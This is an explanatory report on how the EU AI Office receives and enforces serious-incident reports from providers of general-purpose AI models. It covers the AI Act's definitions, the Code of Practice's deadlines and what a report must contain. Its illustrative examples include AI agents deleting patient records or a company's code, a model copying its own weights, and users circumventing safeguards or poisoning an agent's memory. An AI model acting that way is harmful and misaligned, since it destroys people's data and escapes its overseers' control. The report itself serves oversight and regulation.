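# The EU AI Office and serious-incident reports: how one body receives, evaluates and enforces

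## The AI Office and the companies that must report to it

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. The Office's powers come from the Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act requires companies that develop the most capable of these models to report serious incidents to the Office. A serious incident is, roughly, an event that leads to grave harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also been able to demand documents from those companies, test their models, order changes and seek fines.

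The UK and the US also have government institutes that test AI models, but these work by agreement with developers and cannot compel anyone. The EU has put reporting, testing and enforcement in one body, and the first cases under that arrangement date from 2026.

### Which models count

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, and this distinction determines who reports to whom. A model is the trained component. According to the European Commission, it becomes part of a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system that contains a GPT model.

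A general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that definition leaves room for interpretation, the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a numerical rule of thumb. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they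 do not bind the courts.

Most providers of general-purpose models must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but they don't have to report incidents. Only providers of models with systemic risk must do that, and they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and protect it against theft and misuse. Systemic risk, in the definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through products built on the models. The Commission's examples include cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation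 and loss of human control over AI.

A model can enter this category in two ways. If its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models, the Act presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Training compute only approximates what a model can do, so designation allows the Commission to include a capable model that took less compute to train. When deciding, the Commission can consider, for instance, how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use.

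A provider can also rebut the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it, and may argue in the notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties count from the moment the model met the threshold, so contesting the label does not suspend the duty to report.

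### Who the provider is

The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The company can be based anywhere, because Article 2 of the Act, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers "established or located within the Union or in a third country". This matters because most of the companies with models above the 10^25 line are American or Chinese. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it releases a model there.

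"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time by any means, including a download, a cloud service or an interface for programmers. This includes building the model into the company's own product, even if the company never offers the model separately. The European Commission also counts internal use if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company might also market its model only outside the EU, to a customer that builds it into its own product. artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests that the same logic could bring the company that made the model within the Act, but this is an interpretation and no court has ruled on it.

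Companies that adapt someone else's model usually do not become providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A bank that fine-tunes a large American model for customer service would use far less than that, so the American developer remains the provider and must still report incidents with the model.

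### What the AI Office is, legally

The AI Office works as a regulator day to day, but legally it is part of the European Commission. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and provides that references to the AI Office are to be read as references to the Commission. The main provision, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the implementation of these tasks to the AI Office. Under Article 64, the Commission also builds up the EU's expertise in AI through the Office.

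The AI Office has no legal personality, unlike an EU agency such as the European Medicines Agency. It uses the Commission's powers to request documents from companies, and the Commission would decide any fine on a model provider. Because these powers are exclusive to the Commission, national authorities cannot open their own cases against providers for breaking the rules on models, but they can ask the AI Office to obtain information on their behalf.

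For AI systems, by contrast, the Commission and the Member States share enforcement. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a "hybrid enforcement model". National authorities supervise most systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use.

The AI Office has sources of information besides incident reports. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another through which firms that build on a model can report its provider. These channels matter because companies are responsible for reporting their own incidents, and an employee or customer may know of one that the provider has not reported. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate,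 a computer scientist at Oxford, as the Office's lead scientific adviser.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, through a simplification law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law gives the Office new tasks and requires that it receive "adequate resources", but does not name a sum. The Office is still not a body in its own right, because the law kept the old definition, even though the new provisions assign powers directly to "the AI Office".

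### The Code of Practice

The Act requires a provider to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report the relevant information "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds practical detail, including fixed deadlines as short as two days. Independent experts drafted the Code in a process open to companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last covers incident reporting and applies only to models with systemic risk.

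Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter covers incident reporting, so xAI has made the same commitments on reporting as OpenAI and Google.

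Meta announced that it would not sign, and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list either. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed, which seems fair as a count of Western companies, but the gaps are still significant.

Signing the Code gives a company only a limited legal benefit. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate that it meets its duties until a harmonised European standard exists. Compliance with such a standard would create a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities would have to start by assuming that the provider complies with whatever the standard covers. The Code creates no such presumption. The 2026 law makes this explicit, describing codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and it amends Article 56 so that the Commission can no longer approve a code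 through a binding legal act. The Commission must instead assess whether a code is adequate and publish the assessment. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the Member States sit, had already found this Code adequate in 2025.

The practical gains from signing are larger. A signatory can point to measures the Commission has already accepted, while a company that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate and wait for the Commission to assess them. The AI Office also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration objected that the Commission was in effect forcing American companies to sign.

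Meta has the same duty as Google to report serious incidents for any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market. But Google has accepted specific deadlines and Meta has not, so in a dispute over a late report from Meta, the Commission would have to argue about what "undue delay" means.

### When the rules apply

The Act takes effect in stages, and a 2026 law moved some of the dates. The 2026 law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin recorded in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), less than a week before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin. It delayed the dates for high-risk AI systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or in regulated goods such as medical devices, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

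| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models newly placed on the EU market, including incident reporting for those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over providers of those models |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in sensitive uses (previously 2 August 2026) |
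| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers had a legal duty to report, but the Commission could not punish them for failing to do so. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers during that year, and the Commission still regards these dialogues as its tool of first choice. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

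Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows that the amendment did not change this. If one of those models causes a serious incident in January 2027, its provider can argue that it does not yet have to report under Article 55. This gap shrinks as companies retire old models, but it could matter for older open models, which users can download and keep running long after the developer retires them.

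### Two routes for a report

Two articles of the Act require companies to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to providers of models with systemic risk, who report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, who normally report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened.

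Until 2026, providers generally reported incidents with models to the AI Office and incidents with high-risk systems to national authorities. The simplification law added a paragraph to Article 75 that requires some providers of high-risk systems to report to the AI Office instead. It applies where the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. It also applies to systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The first category has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems provided by police forces, border agencies or financial institutions.

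Suppose a large developer builds a tool for screening job applications on its own model and sells it, and a serious incident follows. The developer reports to the AI Office. If a small German company had built the tool on the same model, that company would report to a national authority. The developer would then have to report to the AI Office only if the incident also fell under its own duty as the model's provider.

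The AI Office must promptly forward the reports it receives under the new paragraph to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. Many American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so a report about an incident in Portugal involving one of their tools could go to the AI Office and then to the Irish authority. The new paragraph does not require anyone to inform the Portuguese authority.

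The 2026 law did not postpone Article 73 itself, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without those rules the reporting duty applies to hardly anyone. Until December 2027, companies will probably send very few reports under Article 73, and almost all the reports that the Act requires will come from the providers of the most capable models.

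## What counts as a serious incident

The EU AI Act's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The law sets out this duty in one sentence, Article 55(1)(c).

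Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm. Because the definition refers to AI systems, it fits awkwardly with a duty that falls on the providers of models.

### Keeping track, documenting and reporting

A company's duties under the Code start before anything has gone wrong. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) notes that the relevant information "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. If a company deletes chat logs after 30 days, for example, it cannot reconstruct a conversation that the police ask about two months later. Companies that sign the Code therefore commit to looking for incidents themselves in police and media reports, social media posts,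 research papers and incident databases. They also tell users, and companies that build on the model, where to report an incident, and they keep their records for at least five years.

Providers file their reports through EU SEND, a platform for exchanging documents confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Act does not define "undue delay" in days, but the Code gives signatories two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

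The Act also leaves open when it is "appropriate" to inform national authorities. Under Recital 115, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, the provider should report to both the Commission and national authorities, with no such qualifier. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so the wording of Article 55 supports a provider that informs only the AI Office.

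"Possible corrective measures" are steps that could address the incident. Point (c) requires the provider to report them but not to carry them out. An obligation to carry them out would have to come from point (b) of the same article, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, or from an order by the Commission.

Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal doubts whether this principle will hold in practice, but compares it with the EU's data protection rules, under which notifying a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. Article 55 itself provides only for confidential treatment, including of trade secrets.

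### Which guidance applies to models

The European Commission has explained the term "serious incident" in three places. Only two of them concern models, and neither of those is binding. The July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models explain the term in one paragraph (European Commission, 2025), and the Commission's published answers to questions about the Act repeat that paragraph almost word for word.

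The third text is much more detailed, but it concerns Article 73, the separate duty for high-risk systems. The Commission published it as a draft in September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* expressly excludes incidents with general-purpose models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* also points out. The Commission issued a separate reporting form for those models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

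As a result, the only detailed official explanation of the four harms does not apply to model providers. They can still learn from it, because both duties use the same definition. But a provider that used the draft to justify not reporting could not be sure that the AI Office would accept the argument.

### The four harms

Any one of the four harms is enough to make an incident serious. The harms are broad, and DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that industry has criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. The Act does not even define "incident" separately. The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and gives examples as minor as a misclassification or temporary downtime, so whether an incident is serious depends on the harm that follows.

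**Death or serious harm to health.** *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists explosives attacks among the recent harms that general-purpose AI helped people to plan. A death in such an attack would meet this part of the definition. A more ordinary example is a patient who needs hospital treatment after a chatbot gives them the wrong dose for a medicine. The draft guidance treats an injury as serious if it is life-threatening, impairs the body even temporarily, or puts someone in hospital. It includes psychological illness that interferes with daily life, and the Code also covers mental harm. A breakdown after months of conversations with a chatbot could therefore qualify, although the link to the model would be harder to show.

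**Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Critical infrastructure means the facilities, networks and systems that essential services need, such as power grids and hospitals. The draft guidance treats the loss of essential records as irreversible if nobody can reliably restore them. This would apply if an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own, deleted a hospital's patient records and no backup existed. The guidance also counts damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, and the loss of a power substation that would take years to replace. If a cyberattack planned with a model's help cut power to a city for six hours, the disruption would be serious but probably not irreversible. If the provider cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible, the draft guidance recommends an initial report anyway.

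An infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident. For example, a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model might reject applicants because of their ethnicity, in breach of EU equality law. Sexually explicit deepfakes of real people, also on the 2025 paper's list, could qualify if making them broke EU data protection rules.

Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations is the only one of the four categories defined without the word "serious". Read literally, it would cover a single unlawful use of one person's data. In its draft guidance, however, the Commission counts only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. The same reasoning applies to models, since Article 55 also concerns only serious incidents, but the Commission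 has not extended it to them. The category is also awkward for providers, because deciding whether to report means deciding whether someone, possibly the provider itself, broke the law.

**Serious harm to property or the environment.** An AI agent that wipes a company's only copy of its software destroys property, and the 2025 paper mentions a case in which AI accidentally deleted all of a company's code. An agent that controls a chemical plant's valves could harm the environment by releasing untreated waste into a river. The relevant factors under the draft guidance would be how long the damage lasts, how far it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it.

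The draft's test for property damage is whether it prevents normal use of the object, with a minimum loss of 5% of the purchase price. This works for a car or a building but not for money. The 2025 paper also cites a $25.6 million scam that general-purpose AI helped carry out, and the draft gives no clear way to decide whether such a theft is "harm to property". Reporting a loss of that size would be the safer choice.

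### A definition for systems, a duty for models

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident must be an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system". A model is only one component of a system, but Article 55 applies to the company that provides the model. That company could argue from the literal wording that a model on its own can never have a serious incident.

The Commission's guidelines replace the word "system" with "model" in the definition, so a serious incident under Article 55 is an incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the four harms. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act supports this reading, since it refers to cases in which "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recital 114 adds that the duties for models with systemic risk apply whether a company offers the model alone or inside a product. Limiting the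 definition to systems would also leave Article 55(1)(c) with little purpose, so a court would probably accept the Commission's reading.

The Code reaches the same result less directly. Its glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions, which brings the reference to systems back into a chapter that covers only models. But signatories have also agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance, so the Commission's reading should prevail for them.

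The harder problem in practice is that the model is only one of several possible causes when something goes wrong in a product. Suppose a pharmacy builds a dosing assistant on an American company's model, and the assistant recommends a dangerous dose. If the pharmacy had loaded an outdated list of medicines, the model worked as it should, and under the Commission's guidelines the company probably has nothing to report. If the model misread a correct list, the company must report any serious harm that followed. The Code uses a looser test, based on the model's "involvement", and the model was involved in both cases.

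The American company may not hear about the incident, because Article 55 does not require the pharmacy to tell the company. Signatories therefore commit to giving companies that build on their models a way to report problems, but a pharmacy that fears being sued may stay silent.

According to the Commission's answers, an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is usually also an AI system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. If the same company makes the model and the agent, as is often the case, it cannot avoid reporting an incident by blaming one or the other.

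### How close the link to the harm must be

A model rarely causes harm by itself. Usually a person reads its answer and acts on it, or another program carries out its instructions. The words "directly or indirectly" bring such cases into the definition, but the Act does not say how distant the link can be. The relevant texts describe it differently:

| Text | Required link between the AI and the harm | Does it apply to models? |
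|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | An incident or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm | Yes, as the Commission reads it |
| EU AI Act, Recital 115 | The model's development or use "causes" the incident | Yes, as an aid to interpretation |
| European Commission, guidelines | The same as Article 3(49), but for a model | Yes, but not binding |
| Samwald and colleagues, Code of Practice | The model's involvement directly or indirectly led to the harm, or the provider reasonably suspects that it did | Yes, for signatories |
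| European Commission, draft Article 73 guidance | The harm would not have happened, or probably would not have, without the incident | No |

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make a bomb, gets part of the answer, finds the rest in an old manual and injures several people. The test in the draft guidance is whether the attack would have happened in the same way without the chatbot. If the manual would have been enough, then under that test the chatbot did not cause the injuries. Under the Code, the provider would have to report if it reasonably suspected that the chatbot's answer had contributed, even before anyone knew how much the manual mattered. The Code therefore requires a report earlier and on weaker evidence than the draft guidance does.

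The draft guidance also limits causation by counting harm only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. It excludes unexpected user errors. This limit is hard to apply to general-purpose models because, unlike a recruitment tool with an intended purpose, they have thousands of possible uses, few of which are unexpected.

Deliberate misuse is the most important example. The Code lists help with chemical and biological weapons and with large cyberattacks among the risks that signatories must always assess, so they can hardly call such misuse unforeseeable, even if they argue that a model which answers a criminal's question has not malfunctioned. The Code also calls for their reports to describe any "circumventions" of their safeguards, which implies that incidents can begin with a user deliberately getting around them.

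A broad test could produce too many reports. People use chatbots for so many things that investigators will find one in the background of many deaths and crimes, often without any real connection. If providers reported every such case, the AI Office would struggle to pick out the ones that reveal a dangerous model. The Code requires a reasonable suspicion, which filters out some of these cases. Companies that have not signed the Code have no such standard to refer to, and would have to argue about the meaning of "indirectly".

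### Cybersecurity breaches

The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but such a breach is not one of the four harms listed in Article 3(49). Thieves could copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run the model) without killing anyone, disrupting infrastructure or depriving the company of its own copy. The theft could still be among the most dangerous events the AI Office learns of, because the thieves could run the model without the company's safeguards.

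In its guidelines, the Commission considers that the duty to report covers serious breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and the copying of weights by an outsider or by the model itself. Its reason is that these breaches could affect two other duties in Article 55, to reduce systemic risks and to protect the model against attack. A company that has lost control of its model can no longer fully meet either duty.

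This reasoning makes sense as policy but is legally weaker, because the Act defines "serious incident" by a closed list of four categories and the Commission has in effect added a fifth. Article 55's separate point on cybersecurity requires protection and does not mention reporting. Recital 115 likewise deals with incidents first and then introduces cybersecurity as a further duty.

This matters little for signatories, which have committed to reporting breaches anyway. For a company that has not signed, such as Meta, the Commission would have to rely on non-binding guidelines, and the company could challenge the Commission's interpretation in court. The Commission would have a stronger case if the breach had already led to one of the four harms.

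The Code and the guidelines also seem to describe different kinds of breach. The guidelines refer to breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, which most naturally means attacks on the provider. The Code's deadline applies when the model's involvement "led to" a breach. That wording fits cases where someone uses the model to break into another company's network, or the model does so itself. It fits less well when a hacker steals the weights using an employee's password, because the model did not cause the theft. But the Code expressly includes the theft of weights by unauthorised outsiders, so signatories should report both kinds.

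### Near misses

Article 3(49) covers only harm that has actually happened. If an AI agent at a water utility orders a chemical dose that would poison the supply, but an engineer cancels the order in time, Article 55 does not require a report. Samwald and colleagues call this a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Act does not use the term.

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, is stricter than the AI Act about near misses. It requires operators to notify the authorities of an incident that was capable of causing severe disruption, even if it caused none. The water utility might therefore have to report its near miss under NIS2, while the model's provider would have no equivalent duty under the AI Act.

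Signatories of the Code must take near misses into account in three situations:

- **Reviewing their safety framework (Measure 1.3).** The framework is the document that sets out how a company manages systemic risks. Signatories must reassess it if near misses, with their own model or a similar one, suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.
- **Identifying risks (Measure 2.1).** When signatories list the systemic risks that a model could pose, they must consider what they know about near misses with that model and similar ones.
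- **Updating the model report (Measure 7.6).** The model report explains to the AI Office why a company considers a model's risks acceptable. Signatories must update it if a near miss seriously undermines that explanation.

None of these measures requires a company to report the near miss itself. The AI Office may still learn of it indirectly, because signatories must give the Office access to updated frameworks and model reports within five business days of approving them. Each update lists the changes and the reasons for them, so a near miss that prompted the update should appear there. But the company decides whether a near miss is important enough to require an update, and the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" to update a model report.

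A near miss can also reach the AI Office as part of a report on a real incident. Signatories must include patterns they can reasonably connect to the incident, and the Code gives data on near misses as an example. The AI Office might therefore first hear about the water utility's cancelled order after a similar order had gone through at another utility.

The references to "similar" models assume that companies know about each other's near misses, but the Code does not require them to share this information. They can learn about near misses from public sources or from whatever the AI Office chooses to pass on, but the AI Office receives no regular reports of them.

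In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects providers of models with systemic risk to report "proactively", in addition to their duty to report serious incidents, but it does not say what these reports should contain. A provider could use them to disclose near misses, but neither the Act nor the Code penalises a company for not disclosing one that it considers minor.

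## The deadlines and contents of a report

Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter contains the practical rules behind the Act's phrase "without undue delay". The version that the European Commission published in July 2025 has four measures, which cover how to find incidents, what to report, when to report it and what records to keep. Signatories also commit to resourcing this work in proportion to how severe an incident is and how far their model was involved.

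### Looking for incidents (Measure 9.1)

The Code's deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company could avoid them by not looking. Measure 9.1 reduces this problem by committing signatories to review outside sources, such as news coverage, and to consider the methods for monitoring released models listed in Measure 3.5. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists several of these methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and logging that protects users' privacy. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the list also covers public forums and software repositories, where an AI agent's activity may be visible before anyone complains.

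Signatories only have to "consider" the methods in Measure 3.5, so they can choose different ones, but they commit to reviewing outside sources and to helping users and other companies report. Where a direct reporting channel exists, it can lead to the provider or to the AI Office, so a customer who thinks a provider is ignoring complaints may be able to go to the AI Office instead.

### What goes into a report (Measure 9.2)

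A complete report contains nine items. Items 1 to 7 belong in the initial report, and items 8 and 9 can follow later.

1. The start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimate of them.
2. The harm, and the victim or group affected.
3. The chain of events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly.
4. The model involved.
5. A description of the available material on the model's involvement, such as logs.
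6. What the company has done or intends to do in response.
7. What, if anything, the company recommends that the AI Office or national authorities do.
8. A root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failure or circumvention of safeguards.
9. Any patterns from monitoring that the company can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses.

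Providers would struggle to meet the short deadlines if they had to report the chain of events (item 3) and the root cause (item 8) at the same time. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records. Within a few days, the provider can probably establish which instruction the agent received, which command it ran and when the records disappeared. Finding out why the model issued that command could take weeks of testing.

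Even the first seven items may be hard to complete in time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats it as an open question how much causal detail a first report should include. It also suggests that some facts, such as the number of users harmed, may be better left to a follow-up report because companies often cannot assess them at the start.

The Code lets signatories file incomplete reports. They report "to the best of their knowledge" and must record in the report any information they lack. An unfinished investigation is therefore no reason to miss a deadline, and act legal likewise describes the duty as reporting what is known.

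A drawback of this rule is that a company could meet a two-day deadline with a report that contains little more than a date and the name of a model. The Code requires a level of detail that fits the severity of the incident, but it gives the AI Office no precise standard for rejecting a report that has too little. Signatories may also redact information where other EU law requires it, for example to protect a victim's medical data.

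AI agents make a report's contents harder to standardise, since an incident may unfold over many steps and involve several tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain, including the agent's memory, who accessed it, the tools the agent used and how much autonomy it had. None of these is named in the Code's nine items. A company could include them under items 5 and 8, which are broad, but two companies with similar incidents might give the AI Office quite different material.

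### The Commission's template

The Commission released its template for these reports in November 2025. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the template was available in PDF and Word, and the Commission said it would promote consistent and transparent reporting. Its fields follow the information listed in Commitment 9. Digital Policy Alert describes the template as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c) itself, so it should also be useful to providers that have not signed the Code.

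The Code requires reports in stages, but act legal found no clear field in the template for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. One incident can easily lead to three or more reports, so it would help for a company to state the stage in the text and refer to its earlier reports.

### The first deadline (Measure 9.3)

The deadline for the initial report depends on the type of harm. The last column shows the latest filing date for a company that learns on 1 June that its model was involved.

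| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report | If aware on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 3 June |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 6 June |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 11 June |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 16 June |

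The deadline is counted from when the signatory becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident", not from when the incident happens or when the signatory first hears of it. Suppose hackers break into a bank on 20 May and newspapers report it on 25 May. On 1 June the signatory finds in its logs that the hackers used its model, and on 12 June it confirms that they could not have succeeded without it. The five days are counted from 1 June. The signatory cannot wait until 12 June, because a link that it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" is enough to require a report.

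The wording works less well when the company learns that its model was involved before it has reason to think the involvement mattered. On 1 June, the logs might show only that the hackers had used the model to translate an email. If the company then discovers on 10 June that the model also wrote the code for the attack, a literal reading would put the deadline at 6 June, before there was anything to report. A more sensible reading counts from 10 June, when the company both knows about the involvement and has grounds to suspect a causal link. A cautious company would avoid the argument by filing early and recording what it does not yet know.

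The Code does not define "aware". A large provider receives huge numbers of complaints, and it is unclear whether the reporting period starts when a customer-service worker reads one or when the safety team understands it. The deadlines also apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define either. A company that relied on this exception would have to persuade the AI Office that it applied.

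The deadlines are probably in calendar days. Measure 9.3 refers simply to "days", whereas elsewhere the Code gives signatories five "business days" to send the AI Office an updated safety framework.

### Intermediate and final reports

Until an incident is resolved, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the initial one. Each intermediate report updates the earlier information and adds whatever has become available on the remaining items. A final report with all nine items is due no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved.

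An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the systemic risks connected with it. The qualifier matters because some harm is permanent, such as a death or the theft of model weights that have since been copied. An incident that causes permanent harm can still count as resolved if the signatory has dealt with the remaining risks.

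The company itself initially decides when an incident is resolved. It has some reason to declare this early, because it can then stop reporting every four weeks, but doing so also starts the 60-day period for the root cause analysis.

### A worked example

On 1 June 2027, a provider that has signed the Code learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The incident is resolved on 20 July. If the provider files each report on the last permitted day, the dates are as follows.

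| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | The clock starts |
| 6 June | Initial report with items 1 to 7 | 5 days after awareness |
| 4 July | Intermediate report | 4 weeks after the initial report |
| 20 July | The incident is resolved | The 60 days start |
| 1 August | No report due | A second intermediate report would have been due if the incident had still been unresolved |
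| 18 September | Final report with all nine items | 60 days after resolution |

The deadline falls on Sunday 6 June 2027, and nothing in Commitment 9 moves it to Monday. The AI Office might not receive a full root cause analysis until 18 September, 109 days after the provider became aware. But it would have received an account of the events in early June and an update in July.

Filing the initial report early also brings forward the next one. If the provider files on 3 June, the intermediate report is due by 1 July. The deadline after an early intermediate report is less clear, because the Code's words "at least every four weeks after the initial report" can be read two ways. Suppose the provider files on 6 June, sends its first update on 20 June, and the incident is resolved on 20 July. If the Code allows no more than four weeks between reports, the next is due on 18 July. If it only requires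 one report in each four-week period after 6 June, the next is due on 1 August and is not needed, because the incident has been resolved by then.

If the same breach had also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid, the two-day deadline would have required the provider to file by 3 June.

Signatories may also combine similar incidents that occur "within the reporting timelines" into the reports on the first one, as long as they keep to the first one's deadlines. If the provider learned of a similar breach on 4 June, it could include it in the report due on 6 June, and the AI Office would hear of it sooner than a separate report would require. But if it learned of another on 25 June, it might argue that it could wait for the update due on 4 July, nine days after it became aware instead of five. A narrower reading, under which signatories can combine incidents only until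 the first initial report is due, would prevent this and seems closer to the purpose of the deadlines.

### Keeping records (Measure 9.4)

Signatories must keep the information they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. The provider in the example must keep documents it writes on 18 September 2027 until at least 18 September 2032. If it had recorded suspicious activity in January 2027 that turned out to be connected to the breach, it would have to keep that record for at least five years from the date of the breach.

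The five-year retention rule covers only information that a company has gathered for incident reporting, not all its logs. Pustozerova and colleagues see a related gap in the Act's logging rules for high-risk systems, under which companies must keep logs for at least six months. An attacker who slowly plants malicious instructions in an agent's memory could go unnoticed for longer than that.

### Whom the deadlines bind

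Every provider of a model with systemic risk must report without "undue delay", but neither Article 55 nor Recital 115 of the EU AI Act defines this in days. The deadlines in days come from the voluntary Code, so they don't bind every provider.

Signatories have committed to the deadlines, and the AI Office can check whether they meet them. If a signatory reported a cybersecurity breach after nine days, the Commission would probably still have to show that the delay was undue under Article 55. That would not be hard, because the company had accepted a five-day limit and would need to explain why this case was different.

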